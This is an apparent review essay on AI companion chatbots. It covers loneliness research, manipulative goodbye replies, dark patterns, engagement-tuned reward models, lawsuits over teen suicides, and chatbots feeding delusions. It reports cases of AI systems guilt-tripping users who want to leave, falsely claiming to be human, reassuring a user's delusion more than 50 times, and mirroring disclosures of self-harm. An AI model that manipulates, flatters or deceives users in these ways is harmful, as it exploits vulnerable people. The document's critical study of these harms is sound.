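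Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. That is plausible, but the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier rests on that single question, and she and Folk urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

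Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI intensively at the start of their study tended to keep doing so. A year later, participants who were more engaged with chatbots also spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. All three measurements came from the same final survey, so it's unclear which came first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey, and people whose lives had changed most may have been the least likely to reply.

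People with few friends may be most at risk from AI companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. This may be because AI companions are a poor substitute for friends, or because people turn to them when things are already going badly.

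An experiment can avoid this problem by changing how much people use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Some of them asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

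This is the best evidence that using AI can make people lonelier, but the effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. People who had spent more time on ChatGPT each day did not benefit more from stopping, which counts against the idea that loneliness simply increases with use. Most importantly, 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and giving that up for two weeks is very different from giving up a character one confides in every night.

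### When a character changes or disappears

Users can lose a character when the operator replaces the underlying model, tightens a filter or closes the service. One Character.AI user complained that a favourite character, once adventurous and magical, had become passive and forgetful. This can happen even if nobody has edited the character's description, because its behaviour also depends on the model and the filters.

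After a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that young users filled forums with panicked and grieving posts, and wrote about losing the only "person" who listened. It also reports that adults grieve when a companion app shuts down or an account disappears.

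Users may grieve for a lost character whether or not the relationship was good for them, just as people who quit smoking miss cigarettes. Posts written in the week of a change also don't show how the writers felt six months later. But a sudden cut-off is likely to be hardest on the most dependent users, including those an age limit is meant to protect. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users take their data with them and giving them technical and emotional support when they leave. An operator could announce a closure weeks ahead, let people save their conversations, and use the remaining time to help them find someone else to talk to.

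## How do companion apps keep users from leaving?

When a user says goodbye, many companion apps respond with guilt, pressure or a hint that she is about to miss something. An audit of five popular apps found such replies to 37% of goodbyes. In experiments, these replies kept people in the conversation for roughly 30 to 90 seconds longer, without making it more enjoyable. Companies profit when users stay, but it is harder to establish whether they intend their chatbots to discourage users from leaving.

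### What a longer conversation is worth

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and extras. Advertising revenue depends most directly on how much people use the app. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Games with My Heart* that the app HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat, and suggests similar characters to talk to when the user closes it. With a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation brings the company no direct revenue and raises its computing costs, but someone who chats every day is probably more likely to renew.

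Extras also give the company a reason to deepen users' attachment. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes for their character or furniture for its room. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) also describe a user whose Replika sent blurred "romantic selfies". When the user could not view them, the character replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

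The company behind the companion app Chai has published a method for making conversations longer. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' earlier conversations. The chatbot generates several replies, the reward model scores them, and the software rejects the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. Neither measure distinguishes users who were glad they stayed from users who had meant to stop sooner.

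### Feeling responsible for a character

A character that seems to need its users gives them another reason to stay. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it was not alive but looked after it anyway. A companion chatbot can also tell users that it missed them. Business researcher Julian De Freitas argues that companions both provide care and "appear to require it", so users start to feel responsible for them, according to a summary in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

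*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Reddit post by a Replika user who knew that the character was a program but still worried about it. "How do I ensure my AI is able to go on without me", the user asked. Other Replika users have described guilt about deleting an account or leaving it idle. Designers can avoid creating this burden. Some well-kept Tamagotchis, for example, grew up, found a partner and left home, which gave their owners a happy reason to stop playing.

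### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

Goodbyes are useful to study because users have just said that they want to leave. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), 11% to 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half do so after longer conversations.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp collected 200 replies from each of six apps to a user saying goodbye. GPT played the user. After four exchanges of casual conversation, the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

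| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt by neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
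| Ignoring the goodbye | "So, what's your favourite season?" (invented example) | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, for an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth, the well-being app Flourish, used none. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

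Flourish shows that a chatbot can be friendly without pressuring users to stay. De Freitas has ties to the company that makes it, so an independent audit would be useful, although biased judgement is unlikely to explain the finding of no manipulative replies in 200.

The high rates on some platforms may partly reflect the characters tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and possessive characters are fairly common among the most popular ones on Character.AI. Blocking the door is in character for a jealous mafia boss, but the simulated user had only been making small talk.

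### What "14 times" means

The researchers then tested the tactics in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. After a pop-up prompted them to send a goodbye, Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. People could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

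| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt by neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The study reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14x". That figure matches the rise in messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply, from an average of 0.23 to 3.60, which is an increase of about 14.7 times the baseline. The multiple is so large because at least three-quarters of people sent nothing after a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic produced an average of about 3.4 extra messages and 82 extra seconds. If the neutral group had averaged one message, the same number of extra messages would have been an increase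 of about 3.4 times.

The wording of that reply also guaranteed some of the effect. Jessie wrote, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", so anyone who wanted to find out what it was had to write back.

Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which users answered a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user said again that they intended to leave. In 43%, the user was polite, and some reassured Jessie or offered to talk later. A company that counts messages would record all of these as engagement.

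Still, small delays add up across many users. If a million people a day reacted to the most effective tactic as these participants did, they would together spend nearly 23,000 more hours a day in the app.

### Curiosity, anger and guilt

In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the fear-of-missing-out reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 after a neutral farewell. Enjoyment was much the same in both groups, so it does not explain why people stayed. The tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

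By contrast, people who felt angrier at Jessie's reply sent more messages but did not stay longer, which fits short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?". These links with people's feelings are correlations, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the replies themselves.

Guilt did not explain why participants stayed. This is weak evidence about long-term users, because the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and had no reason to feel responsible for her. Someone who already depends on a companion for comfort may react very differently to "I need you".

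### Why the subtle hook is more attractive to a company

The possessive and needy replies could drive customers away. People who read them were much more likely to want to quit the app and to warn others about it, and thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit. The fear-of-missing-out reply had no detectable effect on any of these, even though it kept people longest. These ratings came from people who read one exchange with a fictional app, so they may not predict what paying customers would do.

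De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest that they can detect it when asked directly, since participants rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They may just not think about it during a conversation. In a 2026 webinar, De Freitas (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*) reported that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived a manipulative intent. The reply therefore seems to work best on people who do not consider its purpose.

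The findings could lead companies to drop only the tactics that annoy people and keep the ones users are least able to resist. De Freitas suggested to the Harvard Gazette that companies paid for engagement might "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". He has also called the unnoticed tactics "particularly pernicious" and suggested that regulators decide which ones are acceptable.

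### Other dark patterns

The clingy goodbye is a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users towards what serves the company, against their own intentions. Joshi and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, reviewed lists of dark patterns from websites, games and social media. They identified 37 that could apply to chatbots and sorted them into five groups.

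| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | A Meta AI character promises to keep a secret that the company will store |
| Misleading information | A chatbot claims to be a therapist |
| Engagement at the expense of autonomy | ChatGPT ends an answer by hinting at something it has not yet revealed |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion discusses a film it claims to have watched |
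| Pressure to spend | Replika advertises that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", beside a total of 10 million sign-ups |

The list gives examples of what companies can do but does not measure how often they do it. It is so broad that it includes the cuteness of a character and the false statements that language models make by accident, and the researchers accept that some users want several of the features on it. Finding a listed item in an app is therefore a reason to look more closely at the app, but does not prove that anyone has been wronged.

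Even a feature meant to help people stop can encourage them to continue. OpenAI responded to concerns about long sessions by adding a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests a break. Joshi and colleagues point out that "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is small text that reads "This was helpful".

Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns in five widely used companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. A researcher followed a script from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and left each app unused for 4 and then 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. All five contained substantial dark patterns that served revenue or engagement. The team recorded 87 cases in which an app misled users or hid or delayed information they needed. Linky also had slot-machine games and sent messages from strangers who might have been people or AI characters. The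 study did not test how any of this affected users.

### Tests with simulated high-risk users

An app can also keep users by never challenging them. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested how Replika responds to people at high risk. They had a language model play nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (part of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them). A clinical psychologist helped choose the descriptions of these users. Each simulated user first got to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend over 40 exchanges, then raised risky subjects in conversations of up to 15 turns.

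A language model classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders talked about compensating for eating, for example by vomiting or fasting, 56.2% when users with PTSD talked about drink or drugs, and 31.2% when incel users described violent fantasies. Replika often mirrored these disclosures or treated them as normal. The researchers chose the subjects to provoke failures, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary users receive harmful replies.

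The study also classified the emotion in each reply. Curiosity was the main emotion in 40% of Replika's replies and caring in 21%, while disapproval was almost absent. Juneja and Lomidze suggest that curiosity keeps users talking. That is plausible, but therapists also ask many questions, and the purpose of the questions can't be inferred from a count of emotions. A warm reply can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user has just disclosed, so *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), another audit of companion apps, classifies each user's message together with the reply.

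### Designed, learned or copied?

Some of this behaviour is clearly designed. The app Cute AI begs users not to leave and then offers two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*. Someone at the company presumably wrote or approved those buttons because they are part of the interface, but a needy sentence in a chat is harder to trace to anyone's decision.

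The model may have learned to cling to departing users by copying people, since human goodbyes often drag on and fiction is full of jealous lovers. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to users and insisted to a married reporter that he and his wife did not love each other, though Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to want a search chatbot to say this.

Training on users' reactions could also teach a model to discourage users from leaving. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 and admitted that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in ways the company had not intended. Knox and colleagues report that OpenAI recognized in its review that optimizing for engagement can make sycophancy worse. Chai does not fit this explanation well. It had selected replies that would prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative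 goodbyes among the five companion apps. Chai may have changed its method between 2023 and the audit, or its reward model may have favoured entertaining replies over needy ones.

These causes can also work together. A model that has learned clinginess from novels will sometimes produce a clingy goodbye, and training on engagement may then make such goodbyes more common.

Researchers could separate the causes by sending the same goodbyes to the underlying model with a plain instruction to be friendly. If the model already tries to stop users leaving, the behaviour probably comes from its original training. If the behaviour starts only after training on engagement data, that training is the likely cause. If it appears only with the company's system prompt, researchers should examine the prompt.

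The companies could settle much of this by publishing their prompts and internal test results. If a company compared a clingy goodbye with a neutral one and kept the clingy version because users stayed longer, it chose the tactic, even if a language model wrote the words.

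## What do the reported deaths, delusions and lawsuits show?

Chat logs from lawsuits and news reports show chatbots reinforcing users' delusions, claiming to be real people and staying in character with suicidal teenagers. The logs are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or of whether a particular person would have been harmed without the chatbot. One of the best-known cases settled before trial, and dozens of others are still in the courts.

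### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, and had grown especially attached to one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its characters to seem human, and that they had drawn her son into sexual conversations and posed as a therapist.

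The New York Times published some of the messages. In one, the character pleaded with Sewell not to hurt himself. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to her, and she urged him to do so. Garcia regards that reply as encouragement to die. The model may instead have been continuing a love story, where asking an absent partner to come home is ordinary. That would not make the product look much safer, because the software would have failed to connect an ambiguous phrase with what Sewell had already written about suicide.

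In January 2026 Garcia settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The federal court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the case settled, no jury weighed the evidence on what caused Sewell's death.

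### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and gave him information that helped him end his life. They sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Watwe reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

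OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By his parents' count, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

The order and wording of the messages matter more than either count. Some of the 1,275 could be attempts to help, since a message that recommends a helpline may also mention suicide. A chatbot can also recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write something dangerous in between.

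On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published the post acknowledging that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That admission does not address what caused Adam's death.

### The man who went to meet a Meta persona

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had suffered a stroke years earlier and had begun to get confused. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", an AI persona that Meta had created. He had met the persona on Facebook Messenger and believed it was a woman in New York. Hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

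Reuters, which reported his story in August 2025, obtained the conversation from his family. The persona had flirted with him, repeatedly told him she was real, given him an address and invited him to visit. A notice at the top of the chat identified the messages as AI-generated. Meta declined to comment on the death.

One causal link is clearer here than in the teenagers' cases, because he made the journey to meet someone who did not exist. The fall was an accident that could have happened on any trip, but he would not have made this one without the invitation. The case also shows that a notice can have little effect when the persona contradicts it, especially on someone who is already confused. There is no evidence that anyone at Meta intended the persona to lure people out of their homes, but a false claim to be human can be dangerous even without that intent.

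### Kentucky's complaint and a school laptop

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, accusing it of marketing its platform as harmless entertainment when the platform had encouraged self-harm and isolation and exposed children to sexual content. Like Garcia's claims, these are allegations, but a state can generally win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled or unfairly treated its customers, without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. A victory for Kentucky would therefore be better evidence of the company's conduct than of how much harm its characters did. The company's bankruptcy may also limit what the state can collect.

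The suit over Gemini on a school laptop concerns a girl who survived. Her parents filed it against Google on 2 November 2026 under the pseudonym Emma Doe, and *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes their complaint. They allege that their daughter, a 13-year-old in North Carolina with no history of mental illness, began using Gemini heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. They say Gemini convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders, coached her to hide her distress from her family, and helped her plan her suicide and funeral.

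The school's monitoring software flagged a document she was writing, and staff and her parents intervened. The family stresses that Google's own products never sent an alert. If that is right, the only alert came from a fairly simple program, although a far more capable one had been discussing the danger with her for weeks.

Emma was not looking for a companion when Gemini appeared in Google Search one day, according to her lawyers at the EdTech Law Center in *Emma v. Google* (2026). Their suit still includes a claim under California's new companion chatbot law, so a judge may have to decide whether the way a search assistant talks can make it a companion. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

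### The wider litigation

OpenAI faces the largest group of lawsuits. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025 were brought on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the claimants allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

California courts have since brought many such cases together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve in the first group, including the Raines' case. By December 2026 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but each family still has to prove what happened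 to its own relative.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas that Mathias had not asked about. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those words are central to ancient ethics, so the count alone is weak evidence. More seriously, he alleges that the chatbot kept philosophizing after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. If he is right, a general-purpose chatbot adopted a persona that nobody had assigned to it and kept it when it should have dropped it.

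On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main accusation as false claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so their agreement does not come from eight separate investigations.

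OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI wants states to regulate the whole industry instead of suing one company.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Much of the legal argument is about whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. This rule generally does not cover services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case families would have to prove negligence, which is harder. The families reply that choices such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate are design defects, like a missing guard on a saw.

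The most detailed early ruling came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to continue, including those against Google. She treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Design and expression are hard to separate in practice. Letting a 14-year-old use the app without checking his age is clearly a design fault, but a character's declaration of love is both an expression and a result of how the company built the app.

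Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the lawsuit because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, one of Garcia's lawyers welcomed the decision as recognizing a grieving mother's right to take powerful companies to court.

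Conway's ruling was preliminary, and other courts do not have to follow it. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid claim. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. The speech question has already come up again in a lawsuit against OpenAI by a widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

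Online platforms can usually also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects them from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI is a less clear case than ChatGPT because a user wrote the character description that the model builds on, but that description is seldom what hurts anyone. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, so her ruling did not decide whether the law applies.

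Companies also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. In another suit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence is stronger when a user hid his intentions than when he spelled them out for weeks and the company's software flagged his messages.

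Some rulings are narrower than their headlines suggest. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. The judge refused because a similar case in state court might not resolve everything, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

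### How a chatbot might feed a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite good evidence against it. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks he talked to the chatbot, which he named Lawrence, for about 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times read the whole conversation and found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT had reassured him each time. Brooks is now among those suing OpenAI.

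Researchers and journalists have proposed a four-part explanation of how such delusions develop, and most of the parts appear in his story. First, a sycophantic model praises a half-formed idea, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the model praises too.

A longer conversation then makes a correction less likely, because the model is continuing a text in which the discovery is already accepted as real. Brooks escaped his delusion after he described his theory to Gemini in a new chat and it put the chance that he was right at close to zero. But when The New York Times gave Gemini and another chatbot, Claude, parts of his conversation with ChatGPT to continue, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's response apparently depended on the text that came before it.

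Stored memory can remove the protection that starting a new chat gives a user. If the software inserts "the user has discovered a new mathematics" into every later chat, a new chat no longer provides an independent opinion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Soelberg had turned on ChatGPT's memory, which helped the chatbot continue the same paranoid story from one conversation to the next.

The fourth part is isolation. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day has less time for people who might disagree, and may come to prefer the chatbot because it never disagrees. The chatbot can also dismiss other people's doubts, for instance by telling the user that pioneers are always misunderstood.

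Each step is plausible, but the illness could also come first. Mania, a state of extreme energy and confidence, often makes people sleep little, talk a lot and believe they have made great discoveries. Someone in the early stages might spend all night with a chatbot because he is already ill. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television, and some of those who now have delusions about AI would probably have had different ones without it. Even so, that would not excuse a chatbot that makes an existing illness worse.

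### What clinicians and chat logs add

Researchers have only begun to test this account, and the review by Diel, Torous and colleagues found no studies of patients with such delusions.

In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The clinicians read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication but became psychotic again three months later.

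It is hard to tell what part the chatbot played, because she had also been taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little before the first episode, and both can contribute to psychosis. Before the relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. A case report can establish what happened to one person in more detail than any survey, but it has no comparison group.

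Danish researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. That is about 7 in every 10,000, but the rate isn't reliable because clinicians rarely asked about chatbots in those years and would have missed many cases. They may also have blamed the chatbot for some delusions that would have worsened anyway. The records also described patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

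*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Moore and colleagues, comes closest to observing the process itself. They analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about 21% of theirs. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were more common in longer conversations. This could be because safeguards weaken over time, or because conversations lasted longer once they had turned romantic. All 19 people had already reported harm, so the study can't show how often similar conversations end well.

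### What a single case can prove

A complete chat log can prove what a chatbot wrote and when, and can show that a safeguard failed. Company records may show that staff knew it was likely to fail. This is often enough evidence for a regulator or an engineer to act, because a persona that insists to a confused man that it is human needs fixing whether or not he acts on the claim.

Proving that a chatbot caused harm requires knowing what would have happened without it. A court decides this for one person, by judging whether the product more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm. Testimony from friends and doctors can help, as can earlier diaries. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, predicts that the answer will depend on the facts of each case. A jury could reasonably blame the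 chatbot for one death and not for another that looks similar.

Even many such verdicts would not show how chatbots affect users overall. Lawyers choose strong cases and quote the worst messages. Court records also leave out people whom a chatbot may have helped, for example by persuading them to call a friend, because they have no reason to sue.

### A small share of 800 million users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million weekly users (0.15% of 800 million) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 560,000 (0.07%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers are large, but they do not establish whether the chatbot caused harm either.

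The figure of 1.2 million does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People bring their troubles to chatbots as they do to helplines, and helpline callers are far more likely to be suicidal than the general public, even though the helpline didn't make them so. The count is also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its detection software wrongly flagged one in a thousand untroubled users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. The software may also have missed people who hid their intentions.

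Many suicides would be expected among ChatGPT's users even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users, or nearly 1,400 a week. Many of those people would have left recent conversations with ChatGPT, and some of the conversations would be disturbing to read. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, but nobody could tell by collecting cases whether it had done either.

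### Which data would help?

Researchers need to compare similar people who had different exposure to chatbots. They could ask patients admitted with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use in the months before, and ask the same questions of people of the same age and background who had not become ill. Chat logs, shared with consent, would be better evidence than memory and would show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms.

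Another method compares the same person at different times. If emergency visits cluster in the weeks after someone starts using a chatbot heavily, and not in the weeks before, illness is less likely to have caused the heavy use. A fixed trait, such as a family history of psychosis, can't explain a difference between the two periods, though a divorce or a lost job could.

Companies could produce the best evidence, since they often give a new version of a model to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random and linked the results to health records, with users' consent and independent oversight, researchers could see whether a warmer model or a longer memory led to more crises. Suicide is so rare that reliably detecting a 10% change would take roughly 17 million people in each group for a year. Hospital visits and new signs of distress are more common, so detecting a change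 in them would take far fewer people. It would be unethical for a company to give people a version it already suspects is dangerous, but it could choose at random who first gets a safeguard it intends to give everyone.

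## How do scammers use AI personas?

Scammers use AI personas to win people's trust before taking their money. The persona may be an affectionate stranger, a grandson in trouble or a police officer, and the victim usually believes it is a real person. Scammers have mostly used AI to help them write, translate and keep up many conversations at once, though some now let it chat with victims on its own. Nobody knows what share of fraud losses is due to AI, because victims often can't tell when a scammer has used it.

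### The three stages of a romance-baiting scam

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds intimacy with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. The scam is also known as "pig butchering", a term many researchers avoid because it dehumanizes victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into three stages, Hook, Line and Sinker.

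The Hook is the first contact. Workers set up dating profiles or send messages that seem to have reached the wrong number. In the first few conversations, they ask about each person's job, family, hobbies and investing experience. They drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and persuade the rest to move to a private messaging app.

During the Line stage, which lasts weeks or months, workers build trust through daily messages, shared interests and an invented life story. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would ask few questions about her work and would not suspect her of wanting their money. Workers bring up investment gradually. When one victim repeatedly refused to invest, the scammer praised this caution and apologized for any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account and began to talk about a future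 together.

In the Sinker, scammers take the victim's money. The victim puts a small sum into a fake trading site, which shows a profit and often allows a real withdrawal, and then invests larger sums. Al Levine told AARP, an American organization for older people, that he met a woman called Daisy online and even took out a $20,000 loan to invest more. His account showed a balance of $1.3 million, but when he tried to withdraw some of it, he was told he owed $216,000 in tax. He lost $271,000.

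### Who does the work?

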